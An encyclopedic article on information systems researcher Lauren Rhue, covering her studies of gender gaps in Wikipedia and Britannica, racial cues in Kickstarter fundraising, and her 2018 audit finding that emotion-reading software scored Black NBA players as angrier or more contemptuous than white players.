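# Lauren Rhue: Career and Research on Bias in AI and Online Platforms

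## Education, university posts and public role

Lauren Rhue is an information systems researcher at the University of Maryland's Robert H. Smith School of Business. Her best-known work is a 2018 study of emotion AI, software that scores the emotions it infers from a face, a voice or a text. She found that two commercial products assigned more negative emotions to Black professional basketball players than to white ones. NBC News cited the research, according to the school's *Facial Recognition Flaws and Deepfake Solutions* (2025). Rhue has also studied race in Kickstarter fundraising and run experiments on whether people correct a biased AI score after seeing it.

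Information systems is the business-school field that studies how organisations, markets and people use digital technology. A researcher in the field might ask whether a shop's recommendation software changes what customers buy, and who earns more as a result. Much of the field's evidence comes from platforms, which are online services that bring together people who want to trade, fund or share. Kickstarter, for example, connects people who have a project with people willing to pay for it, and records what each side saw and did. Rhue's page in the Robert H. Smith School of Business directory, *Lauren Rhue*, describes her methods as empirical and econometric (econometrics is statistics for economic data) and her interest as the effect of platforms on "traditionally disadvantaged populations".

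### Career

According to her curriculum vitae, Rhue earned a bachelor's degree in management science and engineering from Stanford in 2004, then spent four years working outside universities. At Digitas, a marketing agency, she designed A/B tests for clients that included American Express and The New York Times. These tests randomly show visitors one of two versions of a page or advertisement and compare how the two groups respond. In 2007 she moved to DonorsChoose.org, a platform where members of the public pay for classroom projects, and analysed how its donors behaved. One of her first conference papers, written in 2010 with Arun Sundararajan of New York University, was about online charitable giving.

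By then she had begun a doctorate in information systems at New York University's Stern School of Business, where she studied from 2008 to 2014. The proposal she took to doctoral workshops in 2013 was about "digital visibility", meaning what changes when other people can see online what a person does or buys. In early 2014 she spent three months as a research intern at Facebook, where she drafted an experiment on reciprocity and friendship.

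Wake Forest University's business school, in North Carolina, hired her as a visiting assistant professor in July 2014 and as an assistant professor in July 2016. She moved to Maryland as an assistant professor in August 2019, and the school's directory still listed her at that rank in March 2026.

### Women missing from two encyclopaedias

Rhue's first published study of bias, *Gender Bias in Wikipedia and Britannica* (Reagle and Rhue, 2011), dates from her time as a doctoral student. Reagle and Rhue took lists of names from outside the two encyclopaedias and checked who on each list had no article. They used this method because most of the people in any encyclopaedia are men, but so are most of the people in older lists of the notable, so counting biographies cannot separate an encyclopaedia's own bias from the bias it inherits.

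Reagle and Rhue used six lists of names. The largest was the *Chambers Biographical Dictionary*, with 18,495 usable names; the others included a random 1,000 from *American National Biography Online*, *TIME*'s most influential people of 2008, and the women whom the National Women's History Project commemorates. A program searched for every name on both encyclopaedias' sites through Google and compared the titles it found, allowing for some differences in spelling. It inferred each person's gender mainly by counting pronouns, and left the gender undecided where the masculine and feminine counts differed by less than 25% of their sum. Anita Hill's biography was just above that threshold because so much of it is about Clarence Thomas. It had 37 feminine pronouns and 21 masculine, a difference of 28%. Reagle and Rhue checked the inferred genders by hand on two of the lists, about 400 biographies,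 and found no errors.

The shares of people with no article came out as follows.

| Source list | Wikipedia, women | Wikipedia, men | Britannica, women | Britannica, men |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chambers | 11% | 5% | 44% | 29% |
| American National Biography | 31% | 17% | 63% | 69% |
| All six lists | 13% | 5% | 49% | 33% |

Wikipedia had far more articles on women than Britannica, 2,010 to 1,265 for the Chambers names alone. But Reagle and Rhue stressed that Wikipedia was more likely to lack an article on a woman than on a man. Pooling the lists, they found that a woman was 2.6 times as likely as a man to be missing from Wikipedia, and about 1.5 times as likely to be missing from Britannica.

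Wikipedia is the more biased of the two when measured by ratio, but Britannica is when measured in percentage points, since the gap between women and men is 8 points at Wikipedia and 16 at Britannica. A ratio can easily be large when few people are missing. The pooled figures also include the National Women's History Project's list, which has no men and many obscure women. Without it, Wikipedia's missing rate for women drops from 13% to about 11%. The direction of Wikipedia's own gap stays the same in each case, but the comparison with Britannica needs more care. Reagle later wrote in *The Nuance of the Gendergap Statistics* that he had laboured over the sentence in the abstract that states the comparison, and that people still easily misunderstood it.

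The paper's second test leaves out the women-only list. It is a logistic regression, a model that turns a person's characteristics into a probability, in this case the probability of having an article. Reagle and Rhue fitted it to 2,205 people from four of the lists. The model adds up weights into a score z and converts the score with the formula P = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). For a man from Chambers, in Wikipedia, the statistically significant weights give

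z = 4.56 + 1.69 − 3.86 + 0.55 = 2.94,

and so a probability of 95%. The 0.55 is the extra weight for being a man in Wikipedia. Without it, the figure for a woman from the same list is about 92%. The weight for being a man in general, across both encyclopaedias, was small, and chance could account for it. The regression compares odds, so it falls on the ratio side of the question above.

These findings don't establish why the women were missing. If the women on a list lived earlier than the men, an encyclopaedia with better coverage of recent figures would omit more women even without a gender bias. Reagle and Rhue reran the Chambers analysis with controls for historical era and still found the gap in Wikipedia and none in Britannica, which makes that explanation less likely. Surveys at the time found that only about 13% of Wikipedia's editors were women, but Reagle and Rhue drew no causal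 link between the editors' gender and the gap. Article length did not differ consistently between men and women, so the problem seems to be who gets an article.

In September 2009, Reagle and Rhue posted early results, a first list of 23 women without Wikipedia articles. Volunteers on the site's feminism task force took up the list within a day and had started or completed six of the biographies by November. Women's overall share of Wikipedia biographies has changed slowly. It was 16% in a random sample that Reagle and Rhue drew from a 2007 list, and still below 20% of 1.5 million biographies in 2022, according to infoDOCKET's *Bridging Wikipedia’s Gender Gap, One Article at a Time* (2022). The article also cites research by Isabelle Langrock and Sandra González-Bailón, who found that two feminist campaigns had added many women's biographies but that readers had more trouble finding them.

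### Audits and disparities

Rhue's later work on AI uses audits, a method closely related to this design. In an audit, the researcher gives a finished system chosen inputs and compares its outputs across groups, without needing to see the code. For example, an auditor could test a bank's loan-scoring software by submitting pairs of applications that are identical except for the applicant's name, one more common among Black Americans and the other among white Americans, and comparing the scores.

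An audit of this kind can reveal a racial disparity, which is a difference in scores or outcomes between racial groups, whatever its cause. If the bank approves 60% of its white applicants and 45% of its Black applicants, the 15-point difference is a racial disparity whether it comes from the software, a loan officer or a difference in income between the two groups. Finding the cause takes further work, which is much easier for the auditor with identical pairs than for someone who has only the two approval rates.

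### Showing purchases to a crowd

Rhue's doctoral work led to *Playing to the Crowd* (Rhue and Sundararajan, 2019), published in *MIS Quarterly*, a leading journal in its field. Rhue and Sundararajan studied a platform that existed only to let people display things they had bought. The platform verified each purchase, online or in a shop, and users could add a comment on the product. The study examined whether attention from other users affected which purchases a person chose to show. This was difficult because platform records rarely contain identical cases to compare.

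A simple comparison would mislead here because people with interesting purchases attract more comments and may also have more to show later anyway. One remedy is matching, or comparing cases that are alike on measured characteristics but differ in the one under study. A researcher might take a user whose camera drew several comments and find another who had displayed as many purchases, of similar kinds, but whose camera drew none. If the first user goes on to show more photographic equipment than the second, the comments become a plausible reason. But matching can't account for unmeasured differences, so the match is a bad one if the first user is keener on photography and the data don't record it.

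Rhue and Sundararajan combined matching with fixed effects, which remove whatever stays constant about a person, product or period before the comparison is made. To determine when two purchases were similar, they built a model that compares products through text. They added network-based measures to identify products that go together, such as a tripod and a camera, even though their descriptions may share few words.

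Rhue and Sundararajan concluded that what people disclosed was influenced by which other users were paying attention, including users with whom they had no stated connection. Comments were associated with greater similarity among the purchases a person disclosed, which Rhue and Sundararajan interpreted as a sign that consumers "play to the crowd". Writing product reviews was negatively associated with disclosure. They suggested that some people share a purchase because they care about that particular item and don't want to share purchases regularly.

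The result is narrower than an earlier title of the paper, "How Digital Visibility Shapes Consumer Choices", suggests. The data record "purchase disclosure", the term used in the published subtitle. A person could change which purchases they disclose without changing what they buy.

### Press, podcast, banks and classrooms

Most of Rhue's appearances outside academic research came in 2019, soon after she circulated the basketball study. They took place in the month she published an article about it in The Conversation, or shortly afterwards. On 19 January The New York Times ran an article on the "10-Year Challenge", a craze for posting a current photograph of oneself beside one from a decade earlier. The article discussed the suspicion that the pictures might help Facebook improve its facial recognition, and Rhue's curriculum vitae lists it among her media mentions. Three days later she was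 the guest on the WashingTech Podcast, a technology podcast. The episode's page directs listeners to the 2018 study (WashingTech Podcast, 2019).

Wake Forest University School of Business' *Prof. Lauren Rhue featured in Forbes* reproduces comments she made to Forbes later that month. She praised an M.I.T. Media Lab study of facial recognition and warned against large-scale use of the technology without oversight, above all by the police. She also contrasted software that labels faces as male or female with software that labels emotions. Gender labels can be checked against the person, and companies such as IBM and Microsoft had been able to measure their errors and correct for them. With emotions, she said, "it is very difficult to identify the ground truth", meaning the correct answer. She was treating gender as binary, which not everyone would accept, but the contrast does not depend on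 that. A photograph of a face does not establish whether the person was angry, and a company that cannot measure how often its software is wrong will struggle to show that it has corrected the errors.

In April Rhue spoke on the subject to a diversity council in Bank of America's legal department, and in May she spoke at J.P. Morgan Chase, in a session of the continuing education that American lawyers must complete. Her J.P. Morgan talk was billed as an overview of bias in facial recognition and its "corporate legal implications". Corporate lawyers are a sensible audience for the topic because they are among the people who can object before their company buys such software.

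From 2016 to 2018, Rhue taught Analytics in Society, a course on the ethical and legal implications of data that was required for all students in Wake Forest's master's programme in business analytics. In April 2019, she joined a panel on data ethics at a meeting of people who run such programmes. She also has an instructor profile on the online teaching platform Coursera.

### The 2025 grants

Rhue has moved from studying faces to studying text in her newest project. In May 2025 the university's Artificial Intelligence Interdisciplinary Institute gave her a grant for "How Far Is Fair? Measuring Legal Boundaries in AI-Generated Content", in a category that pays $5,000 to $20,000. The grant funds research on how different an AI-generated text must be from a copyrighted original to count as fair use rather than a derivative work. Fair use is the American doctrine that permits some copying without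 the owner's consent, while a derivative work is an adaptation that normally requires it.

The plan, described in the Robert H. Smith School of Business' *Smith Faculty Receive UMD Grants for AI Research Projects* (2025), begins with AI-generated text in the style of particular writers. Experts will judge how similar each text is to the writer's own work. Rhue will then combine several existing measures of similarity into a single measure of distance, test it in experiments with intellectual property specialists and law students, and finally train language models to spot violations. The school suggests the work may benefit less-established writers, who may lack the resources to enforce their copyright.

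A measure of distance would resolve only part of the legal question. American courts also consider why someone copied a work and how the copying affects the market for the original, so they could rule differently on two texts equally far from their sources. The experiments with specialists may show how much distance matters in practice.

In June 2025 the business school added an internal grant for a project of the same title. *20 Faculty Teams Awarded Smith Internal Research Grants* (2025) lists Rhue's partners this time as Il-Horn Hann and Bertrand Stoffel. Both announcements describe work she had yet to do.

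## Racial cues and fundraising success on Kickstarter

Crowdfunding raises money for a project through many small pledges. Kickstarter opened in 2009 and by early 2023 had passed more than $7 billion to artists and entrepreneurs, according to Fortune's *Kickstarter CEO says crowdfunding needs innovation and inclusion is the way* (2023). A creator posts a page with text, pictures and often a video, sets a funding goal and a deadline of at most 60 days, and offers rewards such as a copy of the finished album. Backers pay only if pledges reach the goal by the deadline. Kickstarter then keeps 5% of the money, according to EBSCO. A creator who attracts $4,900 towards a $5,000 goal gets nothing, so slight reluctance among backers can lose the creator all the money pledged.

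Backers usually pay for something that doesn't exist yet, and the promised rewards are not binding, so backers have to decide whether a stranger can and will deliver. Creators try to win their trust with a photograph, a name and an account of who they are and why they care about the project. These details often contain racial cues, meaning anything that may lead a viewer to infer a person's race or a product's link to a racial group.

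### From faces to words

Rhue's work on these cues began with a conference paper, *Who Gets Started on Kickstarter?* (Rhue, 2015). She used facial recognition software to infer the race of people in the user and project photographs of 138,778 projects, then matched projects to account for racial groups' tendency to raise money in different categories. Projects that showed African American people succeeded less often than other projects. African American fundraisers also succeeded less often than other groups, and this effect was larger than that of the project photographs.

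Rhue extended the work to text with Jessica Clark, an information systems researcher at Maryland. Their working paper, *The Consequences of Authenticity* (2020), which they first circulated in 2018, includes a table of words that correlated strongly with race. Clark gave some examples in Smith Brain Trust's *Overcome Crowdfunding Discrimination* (2018). Black fundraisers disproportionately used "Africa", "jazz" and "hip-hop", while "Oregon", "coffee" and "rock and roll" were typical of white fundraisers. The groups also described similar projects differently. When a project had Black subjects, Black fundraisers more often used "community", "God" and "youth", while white fundraisers more often used "hope", "charity" and "help".

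A word like "hip-hop" could put backers off for two reasons. They might infer that the creator is Black and trust the creator less, or they might have little interest in a hip-hop album whoever makes it.

### Who is selling, and what

Rhue and Clark (2022), in *Who are you and what are you selling?*, used data from more than 100,000 Kickstarter projects to separate two kinds of racial cue. A creator-based cue is about the person raising the money, such as a profile photograph of a Black woman. A product-based cue is about what the money is for, such as a picture of Black dancers on the page of a dance project. A white film-maker's project to make a documentary about hip-hop would have a white creator-based cue and an African American product-based cue. Rhue and Clark looked for both kinds in photographs and text.

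They estimated the effects with propensity score matching. Matching on many characteristics at once is difficult because few projects share the same category, goal, length and launch date. The propensity score reduces all the measured characteristics, x, to one number:

e(x) = P(cue = 1 | x),

the estimated probability that a project with those characteristics has the cue. The researcher pairs each project that has the cue with one that lacks it but has nearly the same score, then compares how often the two groups reach their goals. Suppose that a cookbook by a Black chef and one by a white chef both have a score of 0.15. They make a reasonable pair, even if their goals and launch dates differ a little. If there are 1,000 such pairs, and 400 of the projects with the cue succeed against 450 of those without it, the estimated effect of the cue is −5 percentage points.

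African American cues, whether creator-based or product-based, were associated with lower success rates. Asian creator-based cues were also associated with lower success, but Asian product-based cues were associated with higher success. When the creator's and product's cues conflicted, results were closer to those for the product's cue, which Rhue and Clark took as a sign that backers pay more attention to the product. In the 2015 paper, by contrast, the fundraiser's race had the larger effect. Projects with no racial cue had higher success rates than projects with African American or Asian cues, so an Asian product cue may be an advantage only over some other cues.

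The Asian result also differs from the working paper, in which Asian fundraisers had the highest success rates of any group. Clark attributed this at the time to the "model minority" stereotype that Asian people are clever and hard-working. If many Asian creators sell products with an Asian association, the products' appeal could look like an advantage for Asian creators in an analysis that doesn't separate the two. The stereotype would then be a poor explanation, since the later study found a disadvantage for Asian creator-based cues.

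In 2023 INFORMS, an international association for operations research and analytics, gave the study its Bapna-Ghose Social Justice Best Paper Award.

### Is it the backers or the projects?

Matching may have missed differences in creators' wealth. A creator with well-off friends can collect early pledges that make a project look popular, and a creator with savings can pay for a better video. Wealth differs between racial groups in the United States, so these advantages could produce a racial disparity in success even if backers ignored race. The result for anonymous projects has a similar weakness, because a games studio that hides race by using its logo as a profile picture may also be better organised than a first-time creator.

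Software that infers race makes mistakes too. Random mistakes usually make a gap in success rates look smaller. Suppose that 50% of white creators' projects succeed and 40% of Black creators' projects do, but one in five of the projects labelled Black belongs to a white creator. The labelled group's success rate will be 42%, and the gap will look like 8 points instead of 10. The effect of mistakes that depend on a project's quality is harder to predict. If the software misses faces in dark, blurred photographs, for example, it will add some careless projects to the group without cues and make anonymity look less useful than it is. It is also unclear what counts as a mistake, because backers respond to the race they perceive, which may differ from the race a creator would state.

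Experiments can avoid both problems by showing people the same project with different founders. *The Colorblind Crowd?* (Younkin and Kuppuswamy, 2017) combined experiments with an analysis of 7,617 crowdfunding projects. In the real projects, African American men were less likely to receive funding than similar white founders. In the experiments, people rated identical projects as lower in quality when they believed the founder was an African American man. Younkin and Kuppuswamy concluded that the cause was an unconscious assumption about quality rather than dislike or a conscious belief.

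Their second study, published in 2019, was about price. Younkin and Kuppuswamy took a real Kickstarter product, a wooden tray that holds keys and charges a phone, and checked in a survey that people didn't associate it with any race. They then randomly assigned 326 people to one of three versions of its page and asked what the founder should charge. Northeastern University's *Racial bias matters on crowdfunding sites like Indiegogo, Kickstarter, and GoFundMe* gives the average answers:

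| Founder on the page | Recommended price |
| --- | --- |
| White man | $29.11 |
| Black founder | $22.99 |
| Black founder, with text that stressed his race | $25.21 |

The tray was the same on each page, so the product can't explain the $6.12 difference between the first two. The difference disappeared when the page listed the cost of the materials and the time it took to make each tray. People had apparently assumed that a Black founder spent less on production.

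In the third version, the text described the tray as African-American made, and the recommended price rose by about $2. This is weak evidence against Rhue and Clark's finding that African American product-based cues were associated with lower success, because that finding also covers products whose subject or style has a racial association. Kuppuswamy thought that people who saw the label may have felt pressure to be "politically correct". That pressure is probably weaker for backers at home, who are spending their own money and can move on to another project.

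The experiments provide good evidence that a creator's race can change how people judge a project, but participants in the price study did not have to buy the tray. For evidence from actual pledges, the best complement to Rhue and Clark is *Everyone Steps Back?* (2024), a Harvard working paper by Bai, Kerr and colleagues that covers 150,282 American projects from 2009 to 2021. They inferred race from creators' names, and classed the creators of 5.1% of projects as Hispanic, 3.2% as Asian and 1.1% as Black. The last figure is probably too low because many Black Americans have names that are also common among white Americans.

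Bai and colleagues compared success rates with an index of how often newspapers wrote fearfully about migration. When the index rose by one standard deviation, minority creators' success rate fell by 1.9 percentage points, while white creators' rate hardly changed. The average for all projects was 48.8%. The gap between white and minority creators was 4.4% when the index was in the lower half of its range and 9.2% when in the top quarter. In ordinary times, the gap for Hispanic creators was about half that for Black creators, and Asian creators did slightly better than white ones. This agrees more with Rhue and Clark's working paper than with their 2022 result for creators. A name is a creator-based cue, but Bai and colleagues did not separate it from the product.

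Bai and colleagues tested whether minority creators posted weaker projects when the index was high. They scored the projects with a machine learning model and with ChatGPT. Both scores predicted success well, but neither explained the widening gap. The number of minority creators and the categories they chose did not shift with the index either. The pattern also held among 14,722 people who had posted more than one project, which allowed a comparison of the same creator's results in tense and calm periods. An unmeasured trait that stays the same, such as a creator's talent, can't explain why the same person does worse in a tense period. It could still explain part of the gap in calm periods, which is the kind of gap Rhue and Clark measured.

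The loss of support was as large in liberal cities as in conservative ones. Most backers are white and live far from the creators they support, and a project usually needs about 20 backers to succeed. Projects with 11 to 20 backers succeeded 58% of the time, and those with more than 20 succeeded 86% of the time. Minority creators mostly lost out in this range, where a project that might have had 25 backers ended with 15. This can happen when only a few people hold back, even if none of them is aware of it.

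### Expressions on GoFundMe

Yazdani, Chakravarty and Inman (2025), in *The Cost of a Smile*, studied facial expressions in campaign pictures on GoFundMe, where people give to someone in need without expecting anything in return. Donors gave less to Black beneficiaries than to white ones when the faces were highly expressive. Stone, in *Addressing Racial Inequities in Crowdfunding*, reports that the study covered more than 4,100 campaigns. Strong emotion generally attracts sympathy, but donors saw expressive Black beneficiaries as less needy than expressive white ones. The researchers suggest adding phrases such as "urgent help needed" to draw attention back to the cause.

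The judgment differs from the one Kickstarter backers make, which is whether a person is competent and a product is worth having. It is still a problem for the usual advice to fundraisers to be open and authentic, because the same openness can help a white beneficiary more than a Black one. Rhue herself studied a related question in a 2018 conference paper with Lionel Robert on emotional delivery in charitable crowdfunding.

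### Changing what the platform recommends

Creators could try to hide their race. Clark told Smith Brain Trust that replacing a photograph is easy but that removing every racial indicator from a project description is "almost impossible". A creator who manages it may end up with a page so vague that backers don't trust it. These problems are a strong objection to anonymity as a general remedy. Anonymous projects did well in the 2022 study, but their creators chose to be anonymous, and presumably many of them had projects that didn't need a personal story.

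Kickstarter's staff give some projects a "Projects We Love" badge, which makes them more visible. Rhue and Clark found almost no racial disparity in success among projects with the badge, but white and Asian fundraisers received it far more often than Black fundraisers. The badge may reassure backers who would otherwise doubt a Black creator, or the staff may have picked only the strongest projects, which would have succeeded anyway.

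Bai and colleagues found that minority creators were as likely as white creators to get the staff's endorsement in calm periods, but less likely in tense ones. Their minority group was mostly Hispanic, so the study provides little evidence about Black creators.

Kickstarter has a commercial reason to care, since it earns its fee only when a project succeeds. Clark pointed out that Black fundraisers were also significantly more likely to bring in first-time backers. Rhue, however, argued in a 2019 book chapter that platforms' economic incentives conflict with policing discrimination themselves, and she called for governments and citizens to press for protections. In a research review, *An Overview of Crowd-based Markets and Racial Discrimination*, Rhue (2018) also called automation the most promising new way to reduce racial discrimination by the crowd.

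In 2022, Rhue told The Baltimore Sun that predictive models could recommend more Black creators' projects without lowering success rates. This reflects her view that technology can aid financial inclusion, or access to capital and financial services for people who have lacked them.

The claim is plausible because a platform has far more good projects than it can promote. Suppose Kickstarter can feature 100 projects, and a model gives 400 projects the same 80% chance of success. If 40 of the 400 are by Black creators and Kickstarter currently features three of those, it could feature 20 instead and still expect about 80 of its 100 choices to succeed.

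A model trained on past campaigns will learn that backers have passed over Black creators, so it may predict lower chances of success for their projects. Deleting race from the data wouldn't solve this, because words such as "hip-hop" carry some of the same information. The model could also underestimate how much a project would gain from being featured. Kickstarter could measure that gain by featuring some eligible projects at random and comparing them with the rest.

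Research on DonorsChoose, the classroom-funding platform where Rhue once worked, offers some support for her approach. According to Tuck School of Business' *Could Algorithms Create a Win-Win for Both Society and Crowdfunding Platforms?*, Prasad Vana and Anja Lambrecht found that algorithms there could help those most in need without hurting the platform's interests. Labels seem riskier than recommendation models, which can move a project up the page without labeling it. In another study of educational crowdfunding, described in Tulane University's *What crowdfunding reveals about equity appeals* (2026), a label for low-income students could significantly increase funding, but one highlighting racial minority status could have no effect or even deter donors.

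## The 2018 test of emotion-reading software on basketball players' photographs

Three years after she used facial recognition software to infer race on Kickstarter, Rhue audited the emotions that such software reports.

Emotion AI finds a face in a picture and returns a score for each emotion on a fixed list. In 2018 Microsoft's Face API, which other companies could build into their own programs, scored anger, contempt, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness, surprise and neutral, and the eight scores added up to 100%. Face++, a rival service from the Chinese company Megvii, had no contempt score but gave each face a separate smile score out of 100. A high anger score means roughly that the face resembles the ones people labelled as angry when the developers trained the software, not that the person feels angry.

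Several companies were already selling or developing the technology. Institute of Network Cultures' *Choose how you feel you have seven options* (2017) lists Affectiva, SightCorp, Microsoft and Emotient, which Apple had bought. Rhue (2018), in *Racial Influence on Automated Perceptions of Emotions*, described two high-stakes uses. Some employers asked job candidates to answer questions on video and ran facial analysis on the recordings. Other companies were developing software to scan crowds for threats, and named doubt and anger as signs of one. According to The Conversation's *AI is increasingly being used to identify emotions*, many companies also use emotion AI to test how customers react to products such as cereal and video games, where a mistake does little harm to the person in the picture.

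### Four hundred portraits

Rhue used 400 photographs of National Basketball Association (NBA) players from the 2016–17 season. She explained in The Conversation's *Emotion reading tech fails the racial bias test* that she chose them because the players are similar in age, gender, clothing and athleticism, and all look at the camera in a professional portrait. She ran the pictures through Face++ and Face API and compared the scores of Black and white players.

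A raw comparison would mislead if one group smiled more for the camera. Rhue therefore matched players on their smiles, using coarsened exact matching. This method cuts a measurement into broad bands and compares only the cases that fall in the same band. Suppose one band covers smile scores from 40 to 60, and contains 30 Black players with an average anger score of 12 and ten white players with an average of 5. Another band runs from 80 to 100, and contains 50 Black players who average 3 and ten white players who average 2. The gaps are 7 points and 1 point. Weighting each gap by the number of Black players in the band gives an overall gap of

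(30 × 7 + 50 × 1) / 80 = 3.25 points.

A band with players of only one race drops out, since it offers no comparison.

Rhue illustrated the result with two players who had nearly the same smile score:

| Score | Gordon Hayward (white) | Darren Collison (Black) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Face++, smile | 48.1 | 48.7 |
| Face++, happiness | 59.7% | 39.2% |
| Face++, anger | 0.13% | 27% |
| Face API, happiness | 98% | 93% |

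Face API also gave Collison a small amount of contempt and Hayward none.

One pair is weak evidence, because a researcher can pick a striking one from 400 pictures. Across all the pictures, Face++ rated Black players as twice as angry as white players on average, and Face API rated them as three times as contemptuous. Rhue's article doesn't give the averages behind these ratios, so the difference in contempt scores could be tiny. The ratios also appear to come from before she matched the players on their smiles, so differences in smiling could account for part of them. After the matching, both services were still more likely to assign the negative emotions to Black players.

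### Two patterns

The services differed in how the gap changed with a player's smile. A simple equation can express both patterns:

score = a + b × Black + c × smile + d × (Black × smile).

The score is for anger or contempt, Black is 1 for a Black player and 0 for a white one, and smile runs from 0 to 100. The last term is an interaction, which allows the effect of race to depend on the smile. For a Black player and a white player with the same smile, the other terms cancel out and the gap between them is

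b + d × smile.

Face++ scored Black players as angrier at every level of smiling. In the simplest version of this pattern, b is positive and d is zero. If b were 8, a Black player would score 8 points higher for anger than a white player, whether both were straight-faced or smiling broadly.

With Microsoft's service, the gap in contempt appeared when expressions were ambiguous and disappeared as the players' smiles widened, so b is positive and d is negative. For illustration, if b were 4 and d were −0.05, the gap would be 3 points at a smile of 20 and zero at a smile of 80. In her article in The Conversation, Rhue describes this second pattern in terms of anger too, but the paper's abstract specifies contempt.

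Microsoft's gap may have disappeared partly because the emotion scores add up to 100%. A happiness score of 98% leaves only 2 points for the other seven emotions, so two broadly smiling players must have similar contempt scores. The software might still score the same two players very differently when they aren't smiling. The services' different lists of emotions may also explain some of the difference between their results. Face++ didn't have contempt on its list, so it had to score any negative reading of an ambiguous face as anger or another listed emotion.

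### What 400 portraits can support

All the players in the sample were male professional athletes, and Rhue compared only two racial groups. About three-quarters of NBA players were Black at the time, so the white group probably had around 100 players. Because the players were similar, fewer other differences could affect the comparison, but it is also harder to predict from the results how the software would assess a 55-year-old woman in a badly lit video interview.

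The smile scores are also a weakness, because they came from software. If the software underrated Black players' smiles, a Black player with the same score as a white player was smiling more, and the disparity is larger than Rhue's estimate, while overrating them would make it smaller. A smile score also leaves out much of the face, so if Black players lowered their brows more often than white players, they would get higher anger scores even from software that ignored race.

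Nobody recorded what the players felt, so Rhue measured a racial disparity in the software's readings, not its error rate. The missing record is less of a problem for the comparison between Black and white players, since there is no obvious reason for one group to be angrier than the other when sitting for a league portrait.

A researcher auditing emotion AI could rule out differences in expression by changing only the apparent race of the person in a picture. Siva Viswanathan, a colleague of Rhue's at Maryland, and his co-authors have done this for judgments of pain, according to the Robert H. Smith School of Business. They generated deepfakes, or realistic synthetic images, that kept the facial movements used to score pain but changed the person's race or age. White patients consistently received higher pain ratings than Black patients.

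### Later tests

The most direct follow-up is Khan and Stinson's *Auditing Facial Emotion Recognition Datasets for Posed Expressions and Racial Bias* (2025). Khan and Stinson tested two research models, not commercial services, on FairFace, a set of 108,000 photographs of men and women whom human annotators had sorted into seven racial groups by appearance. They then drew up to 50 photographs for each combination of race and predicted emotion, 2,650 in all. They checked these for smiles themselves, by looking for curled and parted lips, so their test doesn't depend on a program's smile score.

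They then took the faces the models had labelled angry, sad, contemptuous or disgusted and counted how many were in fact smiling or neutral.

| Observed race | Smiling, share of negative predictions | Neutral, share of negative predictions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| White | 23.4% | 32.7% |
| Black | 33.0% | 51.2% |
| East Asian | 35.6% | 47.8% |
| Southeast Asian | 37.7% | 41.6% |
| Indian | 35.2% | 53.9% |
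| Latino | 29.8% | 42.7% |

For neutral faces, every group differed significantly from white faces, including Middle Eastern faces at 51.4%. For smiling faces, the differences for Latino and Middle Eastern faces could be due to chance. Black faces did not have the highest figure in either column, so comparing only Black and white faces, as Rhue did, misses much of the problem.

Khan and Stinson concluded that the models were more likely to assign a negative emotion to people who weren't white, even when they were smiling. Their figures support this less directly than it sounds, because they give the share of negative predictions that were smiling faces, not the share of smiling faces that got a negative prediction. If a model labeled 5% of smiling faces and 50% of unsmiling faces as negative, regardless of race, smiling faces would make up 29% of the negative predictions in a group where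 80% of people smile, and 13% in a group where 60% do. The gap in the table could therefore be partly due to how often each group smiles in FairFace. It is still evidence in the same direction as Rhue's, from different models and far more varied faces.

The training data are a possible cause. Khan and Stinson sampled 761 pictures from the two collections used to train the models, and only 4% showed people with the darkest skin tones. About 41% of the pictures were posed, although the collections were supposed to show natural expressions.

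*Unmasking LAION-5B* (2026) extended the question to a huge collection of images from the web. It found that links between race and emotion were "subtle and model-dependent". Links between gender and emotion were stronger, with men overrepresented in images labelled angry and women in those labelled happy. These results describe how two models labelled the pictures in a dataset, so they don't show how a commercial service would score two similar faces.

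The evidence from text is more striking. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) asked 19 language models to rate the same sentences in Standard American English and in African American Vernacular English, a dialect associated with Black Americans. All 19 rated the African American version as angrier. In a separate test, 18 of the 19 rated texts containing names associated with Black people as more aggressive. Törnberg could hold the content of a sentence constant, which Rhue couldn't do with a player's expression. His result makes it harder to dismiss the disparity as peculiar to two old face-reading products.

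General-purpose models also judge people by their faces. In *Like humans, language models demonstrate face-to-character biases*, researchers asked OpenAI's GPT-4o about traits such as trustworthiness, and about 75% of the time it chose the face that human ratings would predict. On competence, it followed the stereotype more often than people did, 88% against about 63%. The experiments weren't about race or emotion, but they suggest that a newer and more capable model won't necessarily be more cautious about judging people by their faces.

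### Would fairer scores be enough?

A company could try to fix emotion AI by adding more dark-skinned faces to the training data, or by adjusting the scores until Black and white players with similar smiles got similar results. Either change might reduce the disparity, but it wouldn't help much if faces don't reliably show emotion.

Many emotion AI products draw on the work of the psychologist Paul Ekman, who argued that people everywhere express a few basic emotions with the same facial movements. In 1967 he travelled to Papua New Guinea to test the idea on the Fore people, whose isolation he thought made them ideal subjects. Crawford's *Artificial Intelligence Is Misreading Human Emotion* (2021) argues that there is no good evidence that expressions reveal feelings, and quotes a scientific review that warns against inferring happiness from a smile or anger from a scowl. A study of actors'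 photographs, reported in The Next Web's *Emotion recognition AI can't determine how people feel*, found that people express the same emotion in different ways. One person may frown in anger while another widens their eyes or laughs. People also use similar expressions for different emotions.

Faces still carry information. People smile at friends and scowl at rivals, and other people usually understand them. Khan and Stinson suggest that developers should treat an expression as a social signal, something a person means to show, and stop presenting their software as a way to detect inner feelings. That seems right to me as a description of what the software could measure, but it leaves little reason to use the software in a job interview. An employer who learns that a candidate smiled for 40% of the interview has learned very little about how the candidate felt, and even less about how they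 would do the job.

The labels used in training also make the bias harder to fix. Developers usually train emotion AI on faces that people have labelled, and Khan and Stinson point to research in which people were more likely to see anger in Black children than in white children. Software that perfectly matched such labels would reproduce the bias and look accurate. As Rhue told Forbes, emotions lack the ground truth that would reveal the error.

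Prégent (2026), in *Technosocial risks of ‘ideal’ emotion recognition technologies*, takes the objection further by supposing that the technology works. Its defenders often assume that social life would be better if people's emotions were more transparent. Prégent disputes this and defends the social value of emotional expressions. On this view, the technology would pose a serious problem even if it were perfectly accurate for every racial group, because people have reasons to choose which emotions they show.

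### Rhue's conclusions

In her article in The Conversation, Rhue warned that facial recognition could turn existing stereotypes into algorithms and embed them in everyday life. Until the software treated Black and white faces alike, she wrote, Black people might need to exaggerate their smiles to avoid a negative reading. She connected this to research suggesting that Black professionals must show more positive emotion than white colleagues to get equal performance evaluations. Robert H. Smith School of Business' *Is Race a Factor in Facial Recognition Tech?* (2022) quotes her example of a sales associate who must be "just over the top friendly" to be seen as pleasant. She also called for some accountability to society, since the people most affected by AI often can't see it operating.

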